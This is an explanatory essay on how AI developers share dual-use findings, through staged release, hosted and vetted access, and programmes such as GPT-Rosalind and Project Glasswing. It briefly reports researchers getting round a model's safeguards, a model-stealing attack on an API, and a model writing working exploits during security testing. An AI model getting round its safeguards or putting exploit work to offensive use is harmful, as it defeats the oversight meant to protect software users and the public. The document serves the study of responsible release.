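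### When several groups hold the same finding

The example assumes that one group decides. In practice, several groups may have the same finding, and it becomes public if any one of them publishes.

Suppose ten independent groups hold a finding that would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The finding stays private only if all ten judge correctly. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

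1 − (1 − 0.1)^10 = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

Three such groups would have a 27% chance of publishing it, and twenty would have an 88% chance.

When several groups could each publish a finding, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can arise even if everyone is trying to serve the common good and people are as likely to be too cautious as too optimistic.

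Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed this secrecy was keeping nuclear policy from public scrutiny, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim to know whether that was a mistake, but the episode shows that the caution of four governments couldn't prevent publication once a fifth party disagreed.

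Giving every cautious party a veto replaces a bias toward publishing with a bias toward withholding. Suppose a finding would do more good than harm, and any one of the ten groups can block its release. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks it is again about 65%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

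A majority vote would avoid both. If ten groups each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that six or more are wrong is only about 1 in 7,000. That figure assumes their mistakes are independent, but groups that read the same papers may well make the same mistake. The groups may also not know who else has the finding, or may be unable to discuss it without revealing it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest a correction that a group can make without talking to anyone. Its decision to publish makes a difference only if every other group has decided against publishing, so it should estimate the release's value on the assumption that they all have. In one version of their model, a release is equally likely to be good or bad, and a group's errors are typically as large as the real differences between releases. A group on its own should publish if it estimates the value at anything above zero.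 If two groups hold the finding, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and with four groups the threshold rises to 1. The standard deviation here measures how much the true values of releases vary. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* likewise argues that whether the unilateralist's curse applies to a group depends on how it reasons.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied their contemporaries have often done great good, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues had conceded that history might not have gone better if everyone had conformed. The post argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, so adding a principle that favours conformity would slow progress.

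This is a fair objection to applying the principle everywhere, but it has less force for the most dangerous findings. The post itself accepts that sharing weapons technology warrants particular caution. One commenter offers a sensible compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." A research group can follow that advice by reaching its own view and then asking a few well-informed outsiders before publishing, which would delay a harmless finding by a few weeks.

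### Should the default be openness or secrecy?

Researchers can't make a detailed calculation for every result, so they need a default. The first argument for openness is that it exposes work to scrutiny. Authors who expect to publish take more care, as Hobbhahn and Chan point out, and other people can find their mistakes. For example, another team could work out much of what had gone wrong with the AI model of planetary orbits because its makers had published their method.

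Openness also affects who holds power. If a company keeps its most useful findings to itself, it gains an advantage that outsiders may not know about. Shevlane and Dafoe note that open research lets the public see some of what laboratories are doing, which people need to hold them accountable. Publication also lets people without connections learn the field and show what they can do.

Supporters of openness concede that it can advance capabilities. The commenter who wants interpretability tools to be widely used says the tools would probably increase capabilities. Nanda generally opposes secrecy, but thinks researchers should consider whether a result would directly help capability work without improving anyone's understanding of models.

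MIRI adopted the opposite default in 2018. Under its policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research, most results would stay inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, as saying the step would be useful because it would generate data about the consequences. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns.

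Fear of helping capability research was only one of MIRI's reasons for withholding research. Its researchers had noticed that they held back from pursuing some ideas because they hadn't yet worked out whether they were safe to share. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. MIRI also thought that its unfinished ideas were of little use to others and that explaining them took time away from research.

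MIRI expected the policy to have "substantial" drawbacks and thought it would face most of them in full. It expected more difficulty in recruiting researchers and raising money, because outsiders would see less of its work. It would also receive less criticism and advice, and give less help to others working on the same problems. MIRI accepted that the policy would matter less if advanced AI was close, because its theoretical work would then have little time to influence capabilities.

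Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the private research its leaders had been most excited about had "largely failed". Nate Soares, then its executive director, didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. By the time of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, MIRI was turning towards policy and public outreach.

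Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since plenty of open research fails too and MIRI was attempting something unusually hard, a new foundation for AI that didn't depend on current training methods. But because the work was private, outsiders couldn't help find out what had gone wrong, and other researchers may repeat the same mistakes. The episode has therefore produced much less of the data Clark hoped for than an open failure would have.

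Soares later defended a more limited kind of secrecy in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He guesses that interpretability isn't yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and he accepts that making the research private now would hinder a field that needs to grow. But he expects that research successful enough to matter for safety will produce serious capability improvements first, and that researchers would then need to continue in private. He would like them to share freely within a network whose members, from several organisations, have promised not to use their insights to advance capabilities. He also thinks that people who want more secrecy should start with ordinary capability research, where the case for it is much stronger.

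One reader objects that if cautious researchers stop sharing their work openly while others continue, the leading systems may come from teams that expect alignment to happen without deliberate effort. This is a real risk if cautious researchers share only within a network that includes a small part of the field. The objection is weaker against withholding one particular finding, because the less careful teams would have to discover it themselves.

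Secrecy has the advantage that a group can still publish later, whereas it can't withdraw a finding once others have read it. MIRI used this argument but also recognised that a longer wait leaves others less time to build on the result and makes them more likely to waste effort rediscovering it. A group that withholds a finding should therefore set a date for reconsidering the decision, much as security researchers set a deadline for publishing a flaw.

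## What can be shared short of full publication?

Short of full publication, a group that holds a dual-use advance can announce the result but withhold the method, give the details to a few researchers, or let people use a model that they can't copy. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, places AI models on a scale of six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. She sees a trade-off along the whole scale, because closed release concentrates power and open release makes risks harder to control.

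### Sharing a tool without its design

A model's weights are both information that anyone with the file can copy and a tool that a computer can run to do useful work. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, argues that developers should separate the two by letting people use a system without giving them what they would need to build their own version. He compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

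This takes two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Some are built into the software, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, and others are procedures. A developer that doesn't want its language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and turn away those who plan to diagnose patients. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to bypass those limits. Without this second set, use controls achieve little, since anyone who has the weights can retrain the model.

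A developer could instead publish some of the information and hold back the rest. Shevlane thinks this works for facts, such as how many warheads a country has, but works badly for know-how, because there is "no sweet spot" at which a person knows enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. His example is Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT. Its makers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Anyone who could write or find that code got the full model, including its offensive replies, while other users couldn't use it at all.

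Those who receive information can also pass it on, whereas a developer that hosts a model can require every user to log in.

### From an announcement to open weights

The table runs from the most closed form of sharing to the most open.

| Form | What a recipient can do | Can outsiders replicate the work? | Can the developer withdraw it? | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | Learn that something is possible | No | No | The fact that it can be done |
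| Full results, method withheld | Check and use the finding | They can test the finding, but not how it arose | No | Clues to the method |
| Closed circle of researchers | Check and build on everything | Only members can | Only future updates | Anything a member passes on |
| Hosted access | Use the ability within limits | They can repeat tests, but not the training | Yes | Outputs, which others can use for distillation |
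| Hosted access with inspection | Also study the model's internals | They can repeat experiments on the model | Yes | Details of the design |
| Filtered open weights | Run and alter a model that lacks some dangerous knowledge | They can repeat tests, but usually not the training | No | Everything in the weights |
| Full release | Run, alter and retrain the model | Yes, with enough computing power | No | Everything |

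Even announcing only that an approach works helps rivals, because they will put more money and people into it than if they were guessing whether it worked.

Hosted access with inspection is the least familiar of these forms. Ordinary users of a hosted model see only its answers, which is too little for interpretability research. Shevlane suggests letting academic researchers run interpretability tests on a private model remotely. They would submit an experiment and receive measurements, while the weights stayed on the developer's servers. This is technically feasible. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research project, already lets scientists study the internals of large models remotely, although those models have open weights and the purpose is to save scientists the cost of running them.

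The more detail a developer returns to users, the more of the model they can reconstruct. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the complete final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, using numerical details that the public programming interface returned along with the text. One layer is far from a whole model, but a service that returned internal activations would give a patient attacker much more information. Developers would therefore probably let far fewer people inspect a model's internals than use the model.

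Limited sharing raises the problem of who gets access. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) discusses "privileged structured access" for academic and other non-industry researchers, so that they can study industry models independently. It also warns that such programmes could entrench existing inequalities if the same well-connected institutions are always chosen, and recommends standard protocols for granting access.

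Developers who want outsiders to have the model itself can compromise by releasing filtered open weights. They leave selected material out of the training data, as Evo 2's developers did, and then publish the weights. Researchers can study and adapt the model freely, but anyone can also train it on the missing material.

### GPT-2 and release in stages

Any of these forms can be released in stages. OpenAI's GPT-2 is an early example. In February 2019 OpenAI published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights, and held back the other three along with the training data and the training code. It released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November, almost nine months after the first release.

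OpenAI used the time to study the risks. It shared the larger models privately with a few universities while releasing smaller ones to the public. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. So before OpenAI decided whether to release the full model, it had evidence that doing so would add little to what anyone could already download. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time, which it considered too unreliable to use alone.

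OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could equally mean that the delay worked, that the original fear was exaggerated, or that nobody noticed the misuse. The experiment had no comparison group, so its results don't show which explanation is right. The Brown students' copy appeared in August, more than two months before the official release, and cost about $50,000 in computing.

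Releasing a model in stages works when a small version is a good guide to a larger one and competitors are slow to catch up. Both conditions are less likely to hold now. Open models follow closed ones so closely that a nine-month delay could last as long as the developer's entire lead. A training method or a scientific finding usually has no smaller version to release first.

### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

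The clearest recent example of sharing findings without the model that produced them comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, by a model it had not released. The results arose much as a newly discovered ability does in safety testing, though they aren't a by-product of safety research. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had set the model about 4,000 problems as an evaluation, after it had reached the top of the scale on existing mathematics benchmarks.

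OpenAI had tried other forms of sharing in the preceding weeks. In August it published ten results from its then-unreleased Astra model. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. On 21 September, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a newer model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. Mathematicians complained that they could hardly check the claim without published proofs.

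By then nine senior mathematicians and physicists had formed a group, AGMAI, to advise AI companies, after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board. AGMAI takes no payment and has no power over any company's decisions. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, it urged companies to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing power they used, and not to turn breakthroughs into marketing.

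OpenAI followed part of this advice. The October release included the manuscripts, summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, the average compute used per result (about three hours of ChatGPT Pro) and the number of problems attempted. It left out the prompts and the compute used on each problem, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

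The title of that article gives 719 because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The 17 affected manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total, but this isn't an error rate, because nobody had checked all the others.

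Outsiders have made limited progress since. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found only seven relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

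A proof is unusually well suited to this form of sharing because readers should be able to check it from the page alone, without trusting OpenAI or having access to the model. A Lean proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the result is new or important, or that earlier work received credit. According to experts who spoke to Scientific American, two of the most exciting of the August results drew on recent ideas without properly citing them.

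The computer may also have checked something other than the proof in the paper. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean code with the written proof and found that they didn't match. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but in a different way from the paper. OpenAI says its models may have produced two separate proofs.

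Correct proofs can also be of little use to readers. The Navier–Stokes manuscript is 166 dense pages long, and NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University as saying that for now it "doesn't teach us much". Some experts had the same trouble with the October manuscripts.

Outsiders can verify almost nothing about how the model did the work. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Sutherland said people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. He also wants the company to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Publishing only the successes is a serious weakness from a safety point of view, because it shows the public that a model is powerful but not which kinds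 of problem it fails to solve.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. The Indian Express' *Mathematicians did not ask for this* describes the concern as a two-tier system in which the companies get ahead of everyone else. If a company keeps a model private for safety reasons, following this request would deprive the public of real findings. It would then be better to release the findings more slowly, verified ones first, as Alex Townsend of Cornell University suggested.

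OpenAI was then more secretive about one result. On 26 October it said its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns whether the mathematics behind a central theory of particle physics is sound. The Hindustan Times article says OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before they release it. Until they finish, the public has only an announcement, but checking first could prevent another hasty withdrawal.

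### Sharing among rivals

AI companies may want to share some safety work with each other even if they keep their products secret. The 2025 Singapore Consensus, by Song and colleagues, describes "areas of mutual interest", research and information that it would be in developers' own interest to share widely. Its first example is carefully defined risk thresholds, such as a level of hacking ability that a company would treat as unacceptable. A competitor that learns the threshold gains almost no commercial advantage, and everyone benefits if fewer companies release a dangerous model, since an accident at one would damage them all.

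Methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities are harder to decide about, because sharing them is risky but rival companies need them to check their own models. A company that tests with plain questions may miss dangerous abilities that a better method would have found. One solution is to publish the danger threshold and the model's score, and to share the method only with people who test models for dangerous abilities.

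Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) make a similar suggestion in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. If an alignment finding could also speed up dangerous capabilities, they would consider sharing it only with people directly building safeguards for powerful systems. But they say this will often be the wrong choice, because it goes against scientific openness and makes the finding harder to check and build on.

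Guest and colleagues name two possible channels, Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several leading developers. Both had said they intended to help with this kind of exchange. But sharing only within a closed circle of developers is flawed because the people best placed to install a safeguard often work for the companies most able to exploit the capability gain.

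Some people interested in safety have therefore proposed a trusted go-between, an outside body that doesn't build models. Suppose a company finds a training method that makes models more honest and also cuts the cost of training by a fifth. The company would give the full method to the go-between, which would test whether the method still makes models more honest without the part that saves money. If it does, the go-between would pass on only the part that improves honesty.

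This works only if the safe part can be separated from the dangerous part, and often it won't be possible. In process supervision, for example, marking each step of a model's reasoning is both the safety measure and the source of the better mathematics scores. The go-between would also be a target for theft, because it would hold valuable secrets from several rivals, and it would need staff and computers good enough to test methods from leading laboratories. No go-between appears to do this for training methods yet. AGMAI advises on presentation and the five physicists are checking a proof, so neither has had to separate a safe part from a dangerous one.

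Even when separation fails, a go-between could confirm that a withheld method works as claimed, which would make a results-only announcement more believable.

### Matching the form to the by-product

The mathematics release suggests that when a scientific finding is published without the model, somebody should check the results first and the write-up should be clear enough to use. A biomarker needs more supporting material than a proof. Other laboratories can measure DNA fragments in their own patients, but they need the exact formula and the selection procedure to know whether they are testing the same claim. If the finding itself is dangerous, the remaining options are to share it with very few people or not to share it at all.

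Hosted access is a good way to share a model's abilities, because the developer can start with the people who most need an ability for defence and widen access later. Interpretability researchers and outside testers also have a good claim to inspect the model's internals. Releasing the weights openly becomes reasonable once an equally able model is already available or defences are in place.

Methods are the hardest to share in these forms. A company can host some of them as a service. For example, a biologist could upload a model of DNA to an interpretability tool and get back a list of features without seeing the tool's code. That won't work for a new way of training, because a developer who wanted to use it would have to hand over its own unreleased model. A training method therefore has to be shared with either a closed circle or everyone. If the method is simple, outsiders may soon reproduce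 it, since AI agents have already rebuilt some tools from little more than an abstract. A closed circle is worth the trouble mainly when the method would speed up dangerous capabilities considerably and the members can use the extra months to get a safeguard working.

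## How do vetted-access programmes work?

A safety filter normally relies only on the user's words. A question about helping a virus enter human cells could come from someone designing a gene therapy or from someone planning an attack, and the wording might be identical. A vetted-access programme adds information about who is asking.

OpenAI and Anthropic both run vetted-access programmes for biology and computer security. Neither company built them to share by-products of safety research, but Anthropic needed a vetted-access procedure after it tested Claude Mythos Preview.

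### OpenAI's exceptions for biologists

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as having "High" capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework. It added stricter safeguards, which it accepts hinder some legitimate research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes an early remedy. Selected institutions that already have a service agreement can ask their account representative for an application. OpenAI considers each applicant's biosafety controls, security and intended use. Approved institutions get fuller answers on dual-use biology from its models but still no help with weapons, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse.

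OpenAI launched a preview of GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for the life sciences, on 16 April 2026, with vetted access and its own application process. The preview was first open to business customers in the United States, and its users included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute. In June, OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide and offered a managed workspace to those without an Enterprise account. The preview ended on 11 September.

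### Getting access to GPT-Rosalind

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the company judges applicants on beneficial use, governance and controlled access. Beneficial use means legitimate research with a clear public benefit. OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form from the preview period, gives more detail on the other two. For governance, an organisation needs a process for reporting misconduct, protection against misuse by its own staff, and a named person responsible for safety. For controlled access, it must admit only people with an approved need, protect their accounts and revoke access promptly. The person applying also had to show a government ID.

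An ID check can confirm that the applicant is a real person, but most of the other requirements concern how the organisation manages itself, so OpenAI relies on its customers to do much of the daily work of controlling access.

OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* sets out the procedure as it stood in November 2026. An employee with authority to represent the organisation completes the verification and describes the planned research. After OpenAI's review, an owner or administrator accepts the terms and prices and activates access. Joining the organisation's workspace doesn't by itself let an employee use the model. The page instructs large workspaces to leave the model off for ordinary members and switch it on only for a group of approved users.

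OpenAI lets customers use GPT-Rosalind only for internal work. They can't build it into a product for outsiders, because that would give unvetted people access to the model's abilities. Customers must also have a qualified person review the model's output before it informs an experiment, a publication or an important decision, as Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports.

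OpenAI offers two levels of access. Discovery covers everyday work such as reading literature, analysing data and planning experiments, and uses the older Rosalind 5.5 model. Research also includes the newest model and requires a further review. OpenAI monitors Research less strictly than Discovery, even though Research includes the strongest model. That makes sense if the further review is good at identifying trustworthy organisations. If it isn't, OpenAI has relaxed its monitoring where wrongly trusting an organisation could do the most harm.

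By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on enterprise customers' data, but approval for GPT-Rosalind doesn't automatically include "zero data retention", under which the company would keep no record of prompts and answers. OpenAI's public instructions explain in detail how to join, but not what would lead OpenAI to remove a customer or how that customer could appeal.

### From a specialised model to a permission

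At first, GPT-Rosalind differed from OpenAI's general model partly in being better at biology. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* compares the June version with GPT-5.5, the general model of the time. GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5% on a medicinal chemistry test, against 25.1% for GPT-5.5, and 21.6% on a genomics test, against 20.4%. The gap was larger on questions about real laboratory procedures, where GPT-Rosalind scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%.

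Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, with no extra training. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. It scored 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, against 28.9% for the specialised Rosalind 5.5, and success on tasks from working scientists rose from 44.0% to 61.3%. These are OpenAI's own figures, measured at the longest thinking time the company tested, but they suggest that a better general model helped biologists much more than the earlier specialisation had.

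A test of hazardous biological knowledge developed by OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific shows what approved users gain from the looser limits. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. When refusals earned no credit, Astra scored 63.3% and GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3%. Dividing each model's score by the share of questions it didn't refuse gives about 89% for Astra and 86% for GPT-Rosalind-6. This adjustment is rough because OpenAI used each model's most common answer from 32 attempts. Still, the two versions seem to have about the same knowledge, as one would expect of identical weights, and to differ in how often they refuse.

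Infobae also gives a third score for GPT-Rosalind-6, 85.0%, which counts every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI uses this score to estimate knowledge that safety training might be hiding. The score is above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability, and the model passed the threshold on three of four biological tests with the same adjustment. OpenAI therefore classes the model as High in biology and chemistry, one level below Critical.

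The older Rosalind 5.5 refused only 1.8% of the questions, so an approved scientist who moves to the new model gets a more capable assistant that also refuses more often. OpenAI lets customers keep using the old model for existing work.

### Sponsored access for biodefence and universities

OpenAI has charged published prices for GPT-Rosalind since 5 October 2026, but it also offers two free routes to access. The first, Rosalind Biodefense, launched on 29 May (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*). It is for people building defences against outbreaks and biological attacks, such as early-warning systems, models of how a disease spreads, and vaccines.

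OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* is open to universities, non-profits, small and medium-sized companies and government-affiliated teams from any country. Applicants describe the work, the people involved, the budget and how they will make the results available to others. Approved teams can use the model for free through a programming interface, so they can build it into their own tools. OpenAI gives priority to projects with a clear plan for sharing their results. That is reasonable in exchange for free access, but some biodefence results are dual-use. For example, a study of what a detection system misses could help someone evade it. The application also includes questions about biosecurity, so OpenAI can at least consider this risk before it approves a project.

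With the same announcement, OpenAI extended access to selected public-health and biodefence bodies in the United States and allied countries. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names three early partners. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how AI can help choose promising treatments for new biological threats. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to use GPT-Rosalind to screen altered enzymes faster, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations is working on faster vaccine development. These are plans, and it is too early to say whether GPT-Rosalind has improved any of the work.

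The second free route, the Rosalind Academic Plan, was running by the end of October. It offers seats to laboratories at US universities. The scientist who leads the laboratory, or a designated deputy, applies and then controls who may use the model. OpenAI approves each laboratory separately, so having an email address at the same university isn't enough to get access. The plan doesn't include the programming interface, so a laboratory can put questions to the model but can't build it into its own software.

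### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but it passes requests for professional biology or drug development to Anthropic's weaker Opus models. When Anthropic announced free and discounted seats for scientists, it confirmed that biologists and chemists could use them only with Opus-class models.

Scientists can get around the limit through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that the programme had enrolled its first participants but did not name them. They could use Mythos 5.1 with some safeguards adjusted for professional research and the rest left in place. Only US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 then. By late November, scientists could apply for access to its successor, Mythos 5.2.

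Anthropic has published much less than OpenAI about what it checks, but is clearer about the data it keeps. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it normally stores Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. Some customers can't accept this because the data include patients' records or unpublished work. For them, Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the data on cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated monitoring still runs on the data, but by default the customer's own staff do any human review.

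This should work well against a stolen account or a single dishonest employee, since an honest employer has good reason to investigate. It would work less well if the organisation itself were misusing its access, because its staff would be reviewing evidence against their employer.

Users can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*, Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. A laboratory that relies on a hosted model has to allow for such interruptions, which could never happen with downloaded weights.

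### Cyber-security and Project Glasswing

Vetted access follows from a safety test most directly in computer security. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers put programs and their source code in a sealed computing environment and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, identified possible flaws and ran the program to test them. It then wrote a report, often with a working attack as proof. Another copy of the model checked whether the reported flaw was real and important.

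The tests turned up thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it, but when Anthropic announced the results in April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws still had no patch. A general release would have let attackers find the same flaws before most of them were patched.

Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. The project began with about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic has since extended it to around 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Mozilla, which was not in the founding group, reported in April that a new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

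Mozilla's figure is better evidence than a benchmark score because its own engineers had to confirm and repair each flaw, but it doesn't show how many attacks the repairs prevented. Finding flaws became much faster than fixing them, and many small open-source projects depend on a few volunteers who now have more reports to deal with. The head start is most useful to organisations with enough programmers to use it.

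Anthropic has since added a more ordinary application process, the Cyber Verification Program. It first gave security teams Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions, and later added Mythos models. Anthropic also uses Mythos in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. This is a useful compromise, because customers benefit from the model's skill through a product that is much harder to use against someone else's software.

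OpenAI had started earlier, launching Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a general coding model. In April it expanded the programme with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model tuned for defensive work. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches AI model GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* notes that OpenAI unveiled GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu, who writes a personal technology blog and had enrolled in OpenAI's programme, describes it as similar to Anthropic's verification programme.

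When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the public version refused advanced cyber requests. The company said it would widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Glasswing and Daybreak both give defenders access first, but Glasswing began with organisations whose software many other people depend on, while Daybreak relaxes restrictions on a model the public can already use in a weaker form.

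### Comparing the designs

| Programme | Who can get in | What they receive | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected OpenAI customers | Fuller answers on dual-use biology | Existing service agreement |
| GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations worldwide | Rosalind 5.5, or GPT-Rosalind-6 after further review | Published prices |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | GPT-Rosalind without the programming interface | Complimentary seats |
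| Rosalind Biodefense | Teams worldwide that build defences | GPT-Rosalind through the programming interface | Free |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life scientists | Mythos with looser biology safeguards | $8 per million tokens read, $40 per million written (Mythos 5.2) |
| Cyber Verification Program | Vetted security teams | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser cyber safeguards | Mythos 5.2 as above |
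| Project Glasswing | Organisations that Anthropic selects | Early access to Mythos for defence | Free credits at launch |

(A token is a word or part of a word.)

In biology, both companies mostly vet institutions. A university or drug company has safety staff, a reputation to protect and a legal identity, and it can discipline someone who breaks the rules. A lone applicant can offer little beyond a name and a stated purpose. But a reputable institution can still employ someone dangerous. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. That laboratory would probably have passed any test of beneficial use. OpenAI requires controls against insiders to address this problem, but the institution has to make them work.

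Checking individuals makes more sense in computer security, where many capable researchers work alone or for very small firms. Damage is also often easier to contain than in biology, because a software company can patch a flaw, while nobody can recall a spreading virus. Excluding independent researchers from a cyber programme would therefore lose a good deal of defensive work for a smaller gain in safety.

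OpenAI and Anthropic now also use much the same technical design, offering scientists the general model with some restrictions lifted. The developer then has only one set of weights to train and test, and scientists get each improvement as soon as it is ready. The drawback is that the public version has the restricted abilities too, and only safeguards prevent people from using them. ERP Today reports that the government's June order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anyone who does the same can use those abilities without passing the check for Mythos.

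A separate specialist model would avoid this problem only if the public model lacked the skill. GPT-5.5 scored only a few points below the specialised GPT-Rosalind on OpenAI's tests in June, so keeping the models separate withheld little capability from the public.

Price alone doesn't seem to restrict access, since Mythos 5.2 costs less than the $10 and $50 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for the public Fable 5.1 in September. Free access is more useful for directing a model towards work that nobody would otherwise pay for. An outbreak-warning system may have no customers until there is an outbreak, so free access through Rosalind Biodefense could enable projects that a paid programme would not.

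### Which results have outsiders measured?

Most published figures on what these models can do for science come from the companies that sell them. OpenAI reported in April that GPT-Rosalind had the best published score on BixBench, a public test of biological data analysis, and beat GPT-5.4 on six of the eleven tasks in LABBench2, another public test. In June it used LifeSciBench, a test it built itself, with outside experts as judges. GPT-Rosalind came first, but Buntz notes that the ranking left out Anthropic's models.

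In an early test, OpenAI worked with Dyno Therapeutics, which designs gene therapies. Dyno supplied unpublished RNA sequences, so the model couldn't have seen the answers in training. The two tasks were to predict how sequences would function and to generate new ones. OpenAI compared the results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of the experts on prediction and around the 84th on generation.

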